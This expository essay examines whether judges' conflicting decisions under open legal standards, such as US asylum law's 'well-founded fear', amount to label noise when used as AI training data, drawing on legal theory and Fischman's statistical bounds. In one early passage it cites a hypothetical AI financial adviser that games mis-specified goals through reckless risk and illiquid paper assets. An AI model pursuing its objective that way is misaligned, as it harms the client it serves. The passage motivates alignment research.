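# Judicial disagreement and inconsistency as label noise in legal training data

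## How court decisions become training labels

Much of the law consists of open-ended tests, which lawyers call legal standards. For example, drivers must take reasonable care, and asylum seekers in the United States must show a well-founded fear of persecution. No statute lists everything that counts as reasonable care, so courts work out what a standard requires by applying it to one case after another. Each decision pairs a description of what happened with an answer, and many machine-learning systems learn from such pairs. Researchers have therefore proposed using court decisions to teach AI systems what legal standards require.

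A label is the answer attached to a training example. Most datasets contain some wrong labels, as when a tired worker tags a photograph of a wolf as a dog, and "label noise" is the general name for differences between the recorded labels and the correct answers. The term implies that a correct answer exists. That is harder to assume for court decisions, because judges applying the same standard to very similar facts often reach different results, and it is not obvious that one of them has made a mistake like the worker's.

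### Rules and standards

A rule ties a fixed legal result to a stated fact. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, where only a driver's speed determines whether they have broken the law. Under a standard such as "drive reasonably", other circumstances also matter, such as fog, traffic or a passenger who needs a hospital. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the difference is largely one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, which makes rules expensive to write. A standard is given its content afterwards, which makes it expensive to apply and harder for people to follow in advance.

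The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes an experiment in which fifty-two programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. The programs issued markedly different numbers and types of citations when run on the same driving data.

The US asylum test is much more open-ended. The Refugee Act of 1980 makes asylum available to refugees, defined as people outside their own country who cannot or will not return because of "persecution or a well-founded fear of persecution". The persecution must be based on race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. In *Matter of Acosta* (Interim Decision 2986, 1985), the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, broke the definition into four elements. The applicant must fear persecution, the fear must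 be well founded, the persecution must be on one of the five listed grounds, and the applicant must be unable or unwilling to return because of persecution or the fear of it.

Even when the test is divided into parts, someone must still decide how much danger makes a fear well founded. The U.S. government once argued that persecution had to be more likely than not, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). The majority borrowed an example from a scholar of refugee law, in which a country kills every tenth adult man or sends him to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escapes that country has a well-founded fear of returning, so a one-in-ten chance of persecution can be enough. Few applicants can put a percentage on their risk, however, and the justices declined to describe in detail how the test should work. They wrote that "well-founded fear" gets its "concrete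 meaning through a process of case-by-case adjudication".

### Why anyone would train on decisions

The case for using court decisions in AI starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what one wants. Nay imagines an AI financial adviser told to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement. It takes wild risks, because a small chance of an enormous fortune raises the average. When the designers change the goal to maximising the probability of a comfortable minimum, the adviser builds up assets that are valuable only on paper, because selling them would make their price collapse. Each change fixes one problem, but nobody can list all the problems beforehand.

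Human clients face the same problem with human advisers, and the law addresses it with a standard. A fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to serve another's interests, must act loyally even in situations the contract doesn't cover. According to Nay, adding "serve as a fiduciary to me" to the instructions would bring in a large stock of past conduct that courts have already judged. Nay also thinks that AI reverses where the effort usually falls. Instilling a standard in a model takes a lot of effort, but using it afterwards takes little, because the model can apply it to situations that no drafter foresaw. Stanford Law School's *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Law as Data* (2022) describes the plan similarly, with machine learning starting from the standards that courts have long defined case by case. The idea has since become part of a wider research programme. *Legal Alignment for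 Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a field that draws on both the content of legal rules and the methods lawyers use to interpret them.

### Who decides a case

In a US immigration court, a single judge rules on an asylum claim. An appeal goes to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a regional federal court of appeals, where a panel of three judges normally decides by majority. The Supreme Court's nine justices take a small number of cases after that. Other systems use panels from the start. At the European Court of Human Rights, three-judge committees handle claims that fall under well-established case law, seven-judge Chambers decide others by majority vote, and a seventeen-judge Grand Chamber hears some cases on referral (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024, *Through the Lens of Split Vote*).

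Luz Cardoza-Fonseca, a Nicaraguan, sought asylum in the United States. Her brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his political activities, though she had not been politically active herself. The immigration judge denied her claim, and the Board of Immigration Appeals agreed. The court of appeals held that both had used too strict a test, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling by six votes to three. Neither court granted her asylum; her claim went back to the Board to be reconsidered under the correct test. Someone building a dataset could label her facts "denied" or "applicant wins on appeal", depending on which stage's decision they had.

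### From case file to data row

The simplest row of legal training data pairs the facts of a case with its outcome. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) uses European human rights judgments about the right to a fair trial. The model received the facts section of each judgment, and the label recorded whether the court found a violation.

Nay built a more elaborate dataset from US decisions on fiduciary duty. Nay started with over 18,000 opinions, kept the thousand that discussed the duty most, and had a language model rewrite them as sequences of steps. Each step consisted of a state of the world, an action somebody took, and a "legal reward" that recorded the court's view of the action as positive, negative or unsure. In one step, a bank adds six expensive, poorly performing funds to its employees' retirement plan, and the reward is negative. Some other steps from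 the same opinion open with the words "Plaintiffs allege", so their labels may apply to conduct that nobody had yet proved. Nay left out the steps marked "unsure" when testing models on the data.

Immigration court records contain much less detail, but the label still depends on how researchers code the outcomes. In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) studied claims filed between 2007 and 2014 by people who had first applied to the immigration agency and failed. They coded each claim as granted or not granted. Judges granted 29.6 percent of the claims and denied 10.3 percent. Applicants withdrew or abandoned another 23.9 percent, and the remaining 36.2 percent ended in some other way, such as administrative closure. An influential earlier study, *Refugee Roulette* (2007) by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, left out claims that ended without a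 ruling on the merits. The success rate for Auerbach and Sobel's claims is about 30 percent if every outcome other than a grant counts as a failure, and about 74 percent if only grants and denials are counted. Auerbach and Sobel wanted to compare judges, and for that purpose a withdrawal can reasonably count as part of what happened under a given judge. But a model can learn almost nothing from a withdrawal about what "well-founded fear" means, because no one applied the standard.

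Training data can also omit facts that the judge considered. For *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) assembled 5,975,440 rows of immigration proceedings with 234 columns each. Eighty-seven columns concern the judge and thirty-six the applicant's background, but none covers the merits of the claim, meaning why the applicant fears persecution and what evidence makes the fear reasonable. Two claims that match in every column may have been very different at the hearing, so some of the conflict between labels in such data will come from missing information rather than from the judges.

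Datasets built from written decisions keep more information. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) turned 12,375 immigration appeal decisions into records that include a finding on each legal criterion as well as the final result. A drawback of written facts is that the court usually writes them up after deciding the case. The European judgments that Steging and Zbiegień used have this drawback, and Xu and colleagues add that the court's registry generally prepares the case documents, which can slant the wording.

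A recorded outcome can also leave out the reason for it. Asylum is discretionary, so a person may meet the definition of a refugee and still be refused. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a case in which the Board found an Afghan applicant eligible for asylum but denied it, granting a narrower form of protection instead. A dataset row for that case would pair the label "denied" with facts that met the standard for eligibility.

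When a single judge decides a case, the record holds only that judge's answer. No record exists of how the judge's colleagues would have decided it. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, calls these missing answers unobserved "potential outcomes", a term from statistics. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient one drug cannot go back and see what another would have done.

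Panels do leave a record of disagreement, though dataset builders often throw it away. According to Xu and colleagues, researchers have commonly scored models against the majority outcome, so that a 4–3 decision and a 7–0 decision produce the same label. One alternative is a soft label, which stores a set of proportions in place of a single answer. If five judges of seven find a violation, the soft label is 5/7 for and 2/7 against. Steging and Zbiegień compared nine ways of preparing training data, several of which use the individual votes. For a single 5–2 decision, the choices look like this:

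| Way of building the label | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Court's outcome | Violation |
| Share of votes | 0.71 for violation |
| Each judge separately | Seven copies, five marked "violation" and two "no violation", each with a weight of 1/7 |
| Any vote for a violation is enough | Violation |
| Any vote against a violation is enough | No violation |
| Unanimous cases only | Nothing, because the case drops out |

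Steging and Zbiegień chose to treat the Grand Chamber, which hears appeals from Chamber judgments, as the authority on the right answer. Most Chamber judgments never reach the Grand Chamber, so the right answer for them is missing. They call this label indeterminacy and distinguish it from the older dispute in legal philosophy about whether the law always has an answer.

### Three readings of a divergent decision

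In a hypothetical asylum case, a printer fled her country after producing leaflets for an opposition party. Police had questioned her twice and let her go unharmed. Her cousin, a party member, is in prison, and since she left, officers have been asking her neighbours where she went. No one disputes her account. Judge A grants asylum because the cousin's imprisonment and the continuing inquiries make persecution a reasonable possibility. Judge B, given the same file, denies it because the police released her unharmed both times and she only printed leaflets rather than leading the party. A training set that included both decisions would contain the same description with two different labels.

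On the *error reading*, one of the judges got the law wrong. If the standard, properly understood, does cover the printer, then Judge B's denial is label noise in the strict sense, and whoever prepares the data should correct or remove it. The model should learn to grant claims like hers as confidently as if Judge B had never ruled. But whoever prepares the data has to know which decision is wrong, and they can't tell from the two rows alone.

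Under the *distribution reading*, the model should learn the spread of judges' answers. If seven in ten judges on the bench would grant the printer's claim, the right label is 0.7, and a model that is almost certain she should win is wrong, even though most judges would side with her. Two decisions are a very small sample for estimating that figure.

On the *underdetermination reading*, the law permits either result, so both judges stayed within it. The statute and precedents rule out many answers in other cases, but they do not settle whether this woman's fear is well founded. The model should learn that the standard leaves her case open. A trainer might add a third label for such cases, or not penalise the model for defending either outcome. A soft label of 0.7 would not convey this, because it describes how judges divide rather than what the law permits. Judges could split nine to one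 on a case the law leaves open, or evenly on a case it settles if half of them had misread the same precedent.

Fischman makes two of these ideas measurable by defining error as the share of decisions that conflict with the result the law requires, and indeterminacy as the share of cases in which the law requires no unique result. A single court can have both. Judge B may be plainly wrong about the printer, while both judges are within the law when they disagree about the next applicant. The two pairs of rows would look the same in the training data.

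## Legal theory: whether hard cases have right answers

A divergent decision can be an error only if the case had a correct answer. Some asylum cases clearly do. In the Supreme Court's one-in-ten example, a judge would be wrong to find that someone who had escaped the country lacked a well-founded fear of persecution. The printer's case is harder because two competent judges who know the same facts and precedents disagree about it. Philosophers of law have long argued over whether such cases have right answers.

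### Hart's plain cases and open fringe

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that some hard cases have no right answer. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles and roller skates share some features with cars and lack others, and no convention among English speakers settles whether the word covers them. Hart calls this indeterminacy in rules "open texture". Whoever decides such a case compares it with the plain ones and may have good reasons for the answer, but is still choosing between alternatives the rule leaves open.

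Better drafting would not remove the problem, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in situations they failed to imagine. The people who banned vehicles preferred a quiet park to one with cars, but they never considered whether quiet also mattered more than children's fun with electric toy cars. In *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Bix reads this as mainly a policy argument that judges should apply rules in a way that leaves room for later choices. If so, the number of open cases depends on how a legal system treats its rules as well as on the limits of language.

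Standards leave more undecided than rules do. Hart's example is a law that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate". A rate that exploits the public's need for a vital service is plainly unfair, and so is one too low to give any firm a reason to provide it. Between those extremes, Hart sees no uniquely correct figure, only reasonable compromises between competing interests. Reasonable care is a similar standard, because nobody has weighed in advance all the interests that might conflict. Stopping to look and listen is almost no burden to a driver, unless a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. If "well-founded fear" is a standard of this kind, Judge A and Judge B may both have exercised discretion that the law gave them.

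Hart held that judges can be wrong even when their rulings are final. In a game with an official scorer, the scorer's rulings are final, but a scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has still misapplied the scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". A top court's decisions are also final but can still be wrong, which matters for anyone who treats them as the correct labels, as Steging and Zbiegień did with the Grand Chamber.

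### Dworkin's best justification

Ronald Dworkin argued that nearly every hard case has a right answer. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim then sign a contract on a Sunday. The public and the legislators are deeply divided over whether that makes it sacrilegious, and few of the legislators had thought about Sundays when they voted. Lawyers would still assume that the contract is either valid, in which case a judge must enforce it, or not valid, in which case a judge must refuse. They have no third category of "inchoate" contracts that a judge may choose whether to enforce.

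Dworkin rejects the objection that "sacrilegious" is too vague to give an answer, because a statute's effect, he argues, depends on more than the meaning of its words. Courts could follow a principle that a vague statute changes the law only in cases that its words indisputably cover. Tom's contract would then be valid, even though "sacrilegious" would still be vague. Dworkin does not recommend this principle, but uses it to show that vague words can produce definite law.

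Dworkin explains what could make a disputed answer true by describing scholars who discuss Dickens's David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, so many questions about David have no answer. Under looser rules, they may assert anything that fits the established facts better than its denial does, because it makes better sense of why David acted as he did. Most interesting questions then have answers, even though the scholars may disagree and cannot prove each other wrong. The question of David's blood type probably still has no answer, since nothing in the novel bears on it.

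Dworkin thinks that American and British law resembles the looser game. He holds that a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than its opposite. One justification is better than another if it fits more of the settled law or, when the two fit equally well, is superior as political morality. Dworkin expects ties to be so rare in a developed legal system as to be "exotic", so one of the printer's two judges is very probably wrong. The exceptions are decisions that the law explicitly leaves to the judge, such as choosing a sentence within a range of three to five years.

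Much of this depends on political morality. If no moral view is better than any other, morality cannot break a tie. Dworkin admits that his essay does not try to show that moral facts exist. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, accepts that the theory depends on most evaluative questions having right answers. So anyone who "corrects" Judge B's label on Dworkin's grounds may have to take a side in a moral argument.

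### Realists and critical legal scholars

The American legal realists of the early twentieth century, and the critical legal scholars who revived their ideas from the 1970s, thought that legal materials settle much less than Hart believed. Solum (1987) collects and criticises their arguments in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*. The realist Felix Cohen wrote that every decision is a choice between rules that fit all the past cases but give conflicting results in the new one. Duncan Kennedy pointed to rules that come with counter-rules. For example, a promise to pay more under an existing contract does not bind if the other side gives nothing in return, but a judge can enforce it by finding that the parties cancelled the old contract and made a new one.

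Joseph Singer argued that outcomes can be quite predictable from the community's customs and the judge's role and ideology, even when the legal arguments do not determine them.

Solum replies to the strongest version, that a judge can justify any result in any case, with some very easy cases. The first paragraph of the article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, and nobody breaks the law by eating ice cream at home. Solum then distinguishes three conditions by comparing the results that a judge could square with the legal materials with all the results that anyone could imagine:

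- The law is *determinate* in a case if exactly one result fits the materials.
- It is *indeterminate* if every imaginable result fits.
- It is *underdeterminate* if the materials exclude some results but leave a choice among others.

Even the hardest lawsuits are only underdeterminate in this sense. The judge in the printer's case may be free to grant or deny her asylum, but not to grant it to her neighbour instead. Fischman uses "indeterminacy" more broadly, to include the cases Solum calls underdeterminate.

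Solum also notes that the easiest disputes never become cases, and that the U.S. Supreme Court selects cases partly because the law leaves them unsettled. Training data drawn from litigation will therefore contain more conflict than the standard of reasonable care produces in everyday life, because drivers who plainly meet that standard rarely appear in the data.

Pi makes a newer sceptical argument in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, which presents one theorem that examples cannot fix the content of a legal rule and another that wording cannot. Pi concludes that any regularity in decisions must have causes outside the law, such as social conditioning. Solum had answered an older argument of this type. Logically, "motor vehicle" might exclude blue Mercedes cars on Tuesdays, but that possibility does not affect how anyone drives or judges, because people share habits of applying words.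 Hart describes a boy who watches his father take off his hat in church. The boy could wonder whether he must use the same hand, but he already has a good idea of what adults care about. A model that learns a standard from decisions needs similar background knowledge, because the decisions alone are compatible with many rules.

### Missing answers and unknown answers

Saying that the law doesn't settle a case can mean either that no right answer exists (*metaphysical* indeterminacy) or that one exists but nobody can establish what it is (*epistemic* indeterminacy). In *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, Etchemendy (2021) examines the realists' arguments against the claims that the law contains answers and that lawyers can find them, and concludes that the first claim survives the challenge from hard cases.

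Not knowing the right answer is easily confused with there being no single right answer. The Princeton dissertation *Enlightened Localism* (1996) defines legal indeterminacy as a lack of determinate knowledge about what a rule means, and then infers that a case could have several equally valid answers, which doesn't follow from ignorance alone. Dworkin compares the issue to whether Richard III murdered the princes: he either did or did not, however long historians argue about it.

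The meaning of a soft label depends on whether the case has a right answer. If the printer's case has one that is unknown, 0.7 could express how confident a model should be that she qualifies, and a better legal argument might move the figure towards 0 or 1. The label can't express that confidence if the case has no right answer, because there is then no fact about whether she qualifies.

### What agreement and disagreement prove

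Dworkin suspected that most people who believe some cases have no right answer do so because reasonable lawyers disagree about them. That inference needs another premise, which he calls the demonstrability thesis. Under this thesis, a claim can be true only if, once all the facts about the physical world and people's behaviour and thoughts are known, anyone who understands the claim must accept it or be irrational. Someone who thinks no other kinds of fact exist will accept the thesis. Dworkin replies that the scholars interpreting David Copperfield in his example have real reasons for preferring one interpretation to another, even though they can't force anyone to accept those reasons. They would still have them even if a machine could predict each scholar's opinions from their blood chemistry. By the same argument, a correlation between judges' backgrounds and their votes would not show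 that the law has no answer.

Disagreement matters more on Hart's view, because a plain case is one on which there is general agreement. If many judges understand the test, know the same facts and still split, the case is not plain. A split caused by careless reading or missing evidence does not show this, so the inference requires ruling out those causes first.

Conversely, judges can agree and still be wrong. In an example from Fischman, two judges decide every case wrongly but in the same way, so they are perfectly consistent. Adding a third judge who is always right increases inconsistency but lowers the error rate.

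It is less clear that an entire legal system could be wrong for decades. Legal positivists hold that law exists because of what people do, such as issuing commands or accepting rules. Bix (2009), in *Global Error and Legal Truth*, argues that if official practice helps make legal claims true, over the long term the law may sometimes just be what officials collectively say it is. Bix allows exceptions where the law borrows a term from another field or where officials claim to be interpreting an authoritative text. If a statute banned "carcinogenic" additives, for example, medical research could show that every court had been wrong about one of them. Asylum judges interpret the words of the Refugee Act, so even a long-standing consensus among them could be mistaken.

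In *Finding Law*, Sachs argues that a legal system could give decisions legal force without letting them change the law on which they rest, but does not claim that any particular system works this way. In such a system, a hundred matching decisions could bind the parties and still all be wrong. Bix's argument concerns a whole profession over a long period, so it gives little support to labels on which five immigration judges happened to agree last year.

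### Whether data could settle the question

Allen argues in *Empirical doctrine* that researchers cannot find out how often the law determines results by studying decisions, however many they study. They can measure how predictable outcomes are and whether judges pay attention to legal authorities, but outcomes may be predictable for reasons unrelated to doctrine (the body of legal rules and precedents). For example, a model might predict asylum decisions very accurately from the judge's name, but its accuracy would not show what the asylum standard requires. To measure whether doctrine determines results, researchers would need their own standard of legal correctness, and Allen argues that adopting one would violate basic features of the institution they wanted to study.

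Others are less pessimistic. Surden, in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, proposes a way to compare how determinate legal decisions are in different contexts. Solum thinks careful study of cases could show how much flexibility judges have, though people would still disagree about how much flexibility makes the law indeterminate. Fischman's method avoids part of Allen's objection because it limits the possible combinations of error and indeterminacy without deciding which rulings were correct. But the objection still applies to the label on an individual case, because a researcher who marks Judge B's denial as an error is making a legal judgment, however much data supports it.

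### Judges who are unsure which theory is right

Judges can also be uncertain about which theory of judging is correct. Cox (2023), in *The Uncertain Judge*, asks what a judge should do if this doubt remains after learning all the relevant facts and law. Cox rejects simply following the theory that seems most likely to be right, because theories also differ on how bad a given mistake would be.

Suppose the printer's judge is 60 percent confident in a theory based only on fit with precedent, and 40 percent in one that gives great weight to justice. On the first theory, granting asylum would be a slight mistake, of size 1, and on the second, denying it would be a grave mistake, of size 10. The expected error is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for granting and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for denying. The judge should therefore grant asylum, despite thinking denial is more likely to be correct.

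These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find because the two theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale. If the second theory's grave mistake counted as only 1 on the first theory's scale, the expected severity of error from denying would be 0.4, and denying would become the better choice. Some moral philosophers think this problem has no solution, and Cox does not defend one. But if judges do hedge this way, a recorded outcome may not even show what the judge thought the law most probably required.

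### Which reading each theory supports

Dworkin's theory supports the error reading. It implies that one of the printer's two labels is almost certainly wrong, and that finding out which requires legal and moral argument rather than a count of judges. Hart's theory supports the error reading for plain cases and the underdetermination reading for cases at the fringe, so whoever prepares the data would have to separate the two kinds of case before correcting any labels. Under Solum's definitions, a model should still lose marks in an open case for an answer that the law excludes.

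The critical scholars who make the strongest claims would extend the underdetermination reading to nearly every case. They also believe that outcomes can be predicted from ideology and custom, which gives some support to the distribution reading, but only as a forecast of what judges will do. A seven-to-three split among judges is not the content of the law under any of these theories. Bix comes closest by allowing that official practice can eventually settle what the law is, but that argument depends on officials agreeing.

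## What decision rates reveal about inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

Immigration courts assign most asylum claims to judges at random, so over enough claims, each judge in a court should receive about the same mix of strong and weak cases. A large gap between two judges' decision rates, the shares of claims they grant, must then come from the judges. Fischman works out how much researchers can learn from these rates without taking a position on what the law requires.

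Besides error and indeterminacy, Fischman measures inconsistency, the probability that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Inconsistency is difficult to measure because only one judge decides each case, even though its definition doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

### Two judges

Suppose two judges each grant 50 percent of claims. They would never disagree if they granted the same half, always disagree if they granted opposite halves, and disagree about half the time if each tossed a coin. The difference between their decision rates is zero in all three situations. Many studies of judges report this difference as the average effect of replacing one judge with another, and Fischman objects that it cannot distinguish a very good court from a very bad one.

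When the rates differ, they do put limits on disagreement. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two judges' grant rates, and let *a* be the share of cases that both would grant. The first judge alone would grant p₁ − *a*, and the second alone would grant p₂ − *a*, so they disagree in p₁ + p₂ − 2*a* of the cases. Nobody can observe *a*, but it cannot be larger than the smaller of the two rates. That gives the least possible disagreement, |p₁ − p₂|. Disagreement is greatest when the two judges' grants overlap as little as possible. If the rates add up to less than 100 percent, the grants need not overlap at all, and disagreement can reach p₁ + p₂. If they add up to more, some overlap is unavoidable, and the most the judges can disagree is 2 − p₁ − p₂. Together:

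|p₁ − p₂| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(p₁ + p₂, 2 − p₁ − p₂)

Supreme Court justices all vote on the same cases, so Fischman could compare these limits with the actual rate of disagreement. In the 2000–2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 percent, according to a database that codes every vote as liberal or conservative. Those two rates are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33 to 91 percent of cases. The justices actually disagreed in 41 percent. Ginsburg voted liberal and Thomas conservative in 37 percent of cases, and the reverse happened in 4 percent.

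### A court of seven judges

For a whole court, inconsistency is the average disagreement over all pairs of judges. Fischman imagines seven judges who grant 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 percent of claims. Their inconsistency must be at least 21 percent, which is the average gap between the grant rates of each pair. This minimum occurs when all seven judges rank the cases the same way and differ only in their threshold for granting a claim.

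Inconsistency is largest when the grants are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. The seven rates add up to 230 percent, so the average case would get 2.3 grants if all seven judges decided it. With an even spread, 70 percent of cases get two grants and 30 percent get three. Of the 21 possible pairs of judges, 2 × 5 = 10 disagree in a case with two grants and five denials, and 3 × 4 = 12 disagree in a case with three grants and four denials. Average inconsistency is therefore 0.7 × 10/21 + 0.3 × 12/21, or 50.5 percent.

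These two arrangements would give a trainer different soft labels. In the first, all seven judges would grant 10 percent of the cases and deny another 40 percent, so half the soft labels would be exactly 1 or 0. In the second, the judges would split on every case, and every soft label would be 2/7 or 3/7. Each judge's decision rate is the same in both arrangements, so decision rates cannot supply the labels that the distribution reading requires.

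### Where in the range a court falls

The lower limit is exact only if judges are what Fischman calls monotonic, meaning that in any pair, one judge would grant every claim that the other would. Judges often break this pattern. In *Monotonicity among Judges*, Sigstad studied courts where several judges vote on the same case. He counted how often, in cases that divided the judges, at least one judge sided with the prosecution while a generally stricter colleague did not. This happened in 35 percent of divided cases at São Paulo's appeal court, 42 percent at the US Supreme Court and 49 percent at Brazil's Superior Court, although the last figure comes from only 76 cases. One pair of São Paulo judges sat together on 59 cases. The first was stricter in 14 percent of them and the second in 3 percent, so they disagreed in 17 percent. Their decision rates alone would have shown only that they disagreed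 in at least 11 percent.

Such reversals can have ordinary causes. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offences but lenient towards white-collar crime. It adds that the judges who vote for the tougher outcome are still, on average, the stricter ones. Disagreement in these courts is therefore above the lower limit, but the judges can still be roughly ranked from lenient to strict.

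The choice of cases can push a court towards the upper limit. Fischman cites a model of settlement by Priest and Klein (1984). For example, when pedestrians sue drivers for failing to take reasonable care, an insurer will usually pay if the driver was plainly at fault, and a lawyer will advise dropping the claim if the driver plainly wasn't. The cases that remain are close, and in the model each has roughly the same chance of success. Judges who would rank all collisions similarly may then have no common ranking for the ones they see. Their grants would be spread evenly over the cases, as in the second arrangement of the seven-judge court.

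Fischman's limits remain valid under this kind of selection only if the selection doesn't depend on which judge has the case, for example because the parties settle before they know who the judge will be. Datasets of published opinions may not meet this condition, since some judges may publish more of their grants or denials than others.

Dividing the cases into types sometimes narrows Fischman's range and never widens it. Suppose half of all claims are religious and half are political. One judge grants 80 percent of the religious claims and 20 percent of the political ones, and a second judge does the reverse. Both grant 50 percent overall, so their overall rates are compatible with perfect agreement. Within each type, however, the judges must disagree in at least 60 percent of cases.

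Another option is to use data from courts where judges vote together. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses a statistical model matched to Sigstad's data to set an upper limit on how often bail judges disagree on average. The limit is useful only if bail judges who decide alone disagree about as often as judges on panels, who may influence one another.

### The trade-off between error and indeterminacy

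Decision rates can also show the minimum share of claims a judge decided wrongly. Suppose the law requires granting 25 percent of claims, requires denying 50 percent and leaves the other 25 percent open. A judge who makes no mistakes must grant between 25 and 50 percent. A judge who grants only 10 percent must have wrongly denied at least 15 percent of all claims, and one who grants 60 percent must have wrongly granted at least 10 percent. A judge within the range may have made no mistakes, but the rate alone doesn't prove it.

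Nobody knows these percentages for a real court. Fischman therefore assumes a share of open cases, tries every position for the error-free range, and keeps the one that gives the lowest average error. If the assumed share is right, the true average error cannot be lower than this. The table applies the method to the seven-judge court, assuming equal caseloads. Each entry is the smallest share of cases the judge could have decided wrongly.

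| Judge's grant rate | No open cases (correct grant rate 30%) | 25% open (error-free range 25–50%) | 50% open (error-free range 10–60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| **Average** | **12.9%** | **4.3%** | **0%** |

If every case has one right answer, the range of error-free rates shrinks to a single number. Average error is lowest when that number is the median judge's rate, here 30 percent. It can then be as low as 12.9 percent, but only if the median judge is always right and all the judges rank the cases alike. If instead no judge ever errs, the range must run from the strictest judge's rate to the most generous judge's, so at least 50 percent of the cases must be open.

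Fischman's "indeterminacy-error curve" plots the minimum error rate for every possible share of open cases. Combinations below the curve are impossible. The curve never rises as the share of open cases grows, so a person who thinks these judges rarely make mistakes has to accept that the law leaves many of their cases open. Someone who follows Dworkin and thinks almost every case has a right answer can accept the same curve, but must then conclude that the judges often get it wrong.

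### Chinese asylum claims in New York

Fischman applied the method to 2,593 claims by Chinese asylum seekers in New York's immigration court in 2003. Using one court, one nationality and one year made the judges' caseloads more comparable. The applicants had all applied to the immigration agency first and failed. Fischman left out people who first claimed asylum as a defence against deportation, because many were in detention and their cases may not have gone to judges at random. Fischman counted withdrawn or abandoned claims as not granted, because applicants gave up more often when they had a stricter judge, and leaving those claims out would have biased the comparison.

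Among judges with at least fifty of these claims, one granted 89 percent and another 2 percent, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between. TRAC's *New York City Immigration Judges ranked by Asylum Denial Rates for Chinese* also shows large gaps over a longer period, fiscal years 2000 to 2005. One judge denied 94.5 percent of 421 claims, and another denied 51.4 percent of 523.

Fischman estimates that inconsistency in New York is between 28.8 and 51.7 percent, with the lower bound falling to 26.6 percent after allowing for sampling error. If each claim had gone to a different randomly chosen judge, at least a quarter of the outcomes would have changed, and perhaps half. Adding more claims of the same kind would barely narrow this range, because the data would still not show how a second judge would have decided the same claim.

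If every claim had one right answer, the judges decided at least 20 percent of them wrongly. If the law left 20 percent of the claims open, at least 10 percent of the decisions were still wrong. The judges could all have avoided error only if at least 84 percent of the claims were open. This threshold is slightly lower than the 87-point gap between the highest and lowest grant rates, presumably because Fischman corrects for chance variation in the rates.

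These figures come from Fischman's working paper, and he may have revised them before the *American Law and Economics Review* published the article in 2014. In a note in the working paper, Fischman acknowledges a problem with the procedure used to allow for sampling error, but predicts that fixing it will change little.

The New York estimates also reflect more than disagreement over the meaning of "well-founded fear". Some judges may interpret those words more strictly than others, and some may be quicker to disbelieve applicants. Nobody disputes the printer's account, so the judges in her case can only be disagreeing about the standard, but many of the New York splits may have been about whether the applicant was telling the truth. A model trained to apply the standard to established facts should not treat those splits as evidence that the standard is unclear.

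### Finding the wrong labels

If the judges' disagreement is treated as error, at least 20 percent of the labels in the New York data are wrong, but the grant rates don't show which ones. The judge who granted only 2 percent might be the one who understood the statute correctly, in which case the overall error rate would be far above 20 percent.

Decision rates put only a weak upper limit on error. If the correct answer in every case were reversed, every correct decision would become an error and every error would become correct, but the recorded outcomes would stay the same. With no open cases, average error in the seven-judge court could therefore be anywhere from 12.9 to 87.1 percent. Fischman thinks the top of such a range is implausible for most courts, but possible where the law is out of date or the legal system is unjust. A researcher could rule out such high error rates by assuming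 that judges are right whenever nearly all of them would agree, but that assumption comes from legal theory, and researchers can't test it with decision rates.

Removing conflict between labels can also make them less accurate. Fischman gives the example of a court with two judges who are always wrong, joined by one who is always right. If the new judge takes a third of the cases, error falls from 100 to 67 percent. But inconsistency rises from zero to 67 percent, because two of the three possible pairs of judges now disagree about every case. A trainer who deleted the labels of the judge who disagrees with the other two, in order to clean the data, would remove every correct label.

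Labels that record a judge's reasons may contain more error than labels that record only results, because a judge can grant a claim that deserves to succeed but give a bad reason for it. The error rate for reasons is therefore at least the minimum error rate for results, and could be as high as 100 percent.

### Separating leniency from consistency

Some of the missing information becomes available when two judges consider the same case in turn. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied Canada's Federal Court, which reviews refugee claims that the Immigration and Refugee Board has refused. A first judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, a second judge holds a full hearing. The court assigns judges almost at random at both stages.

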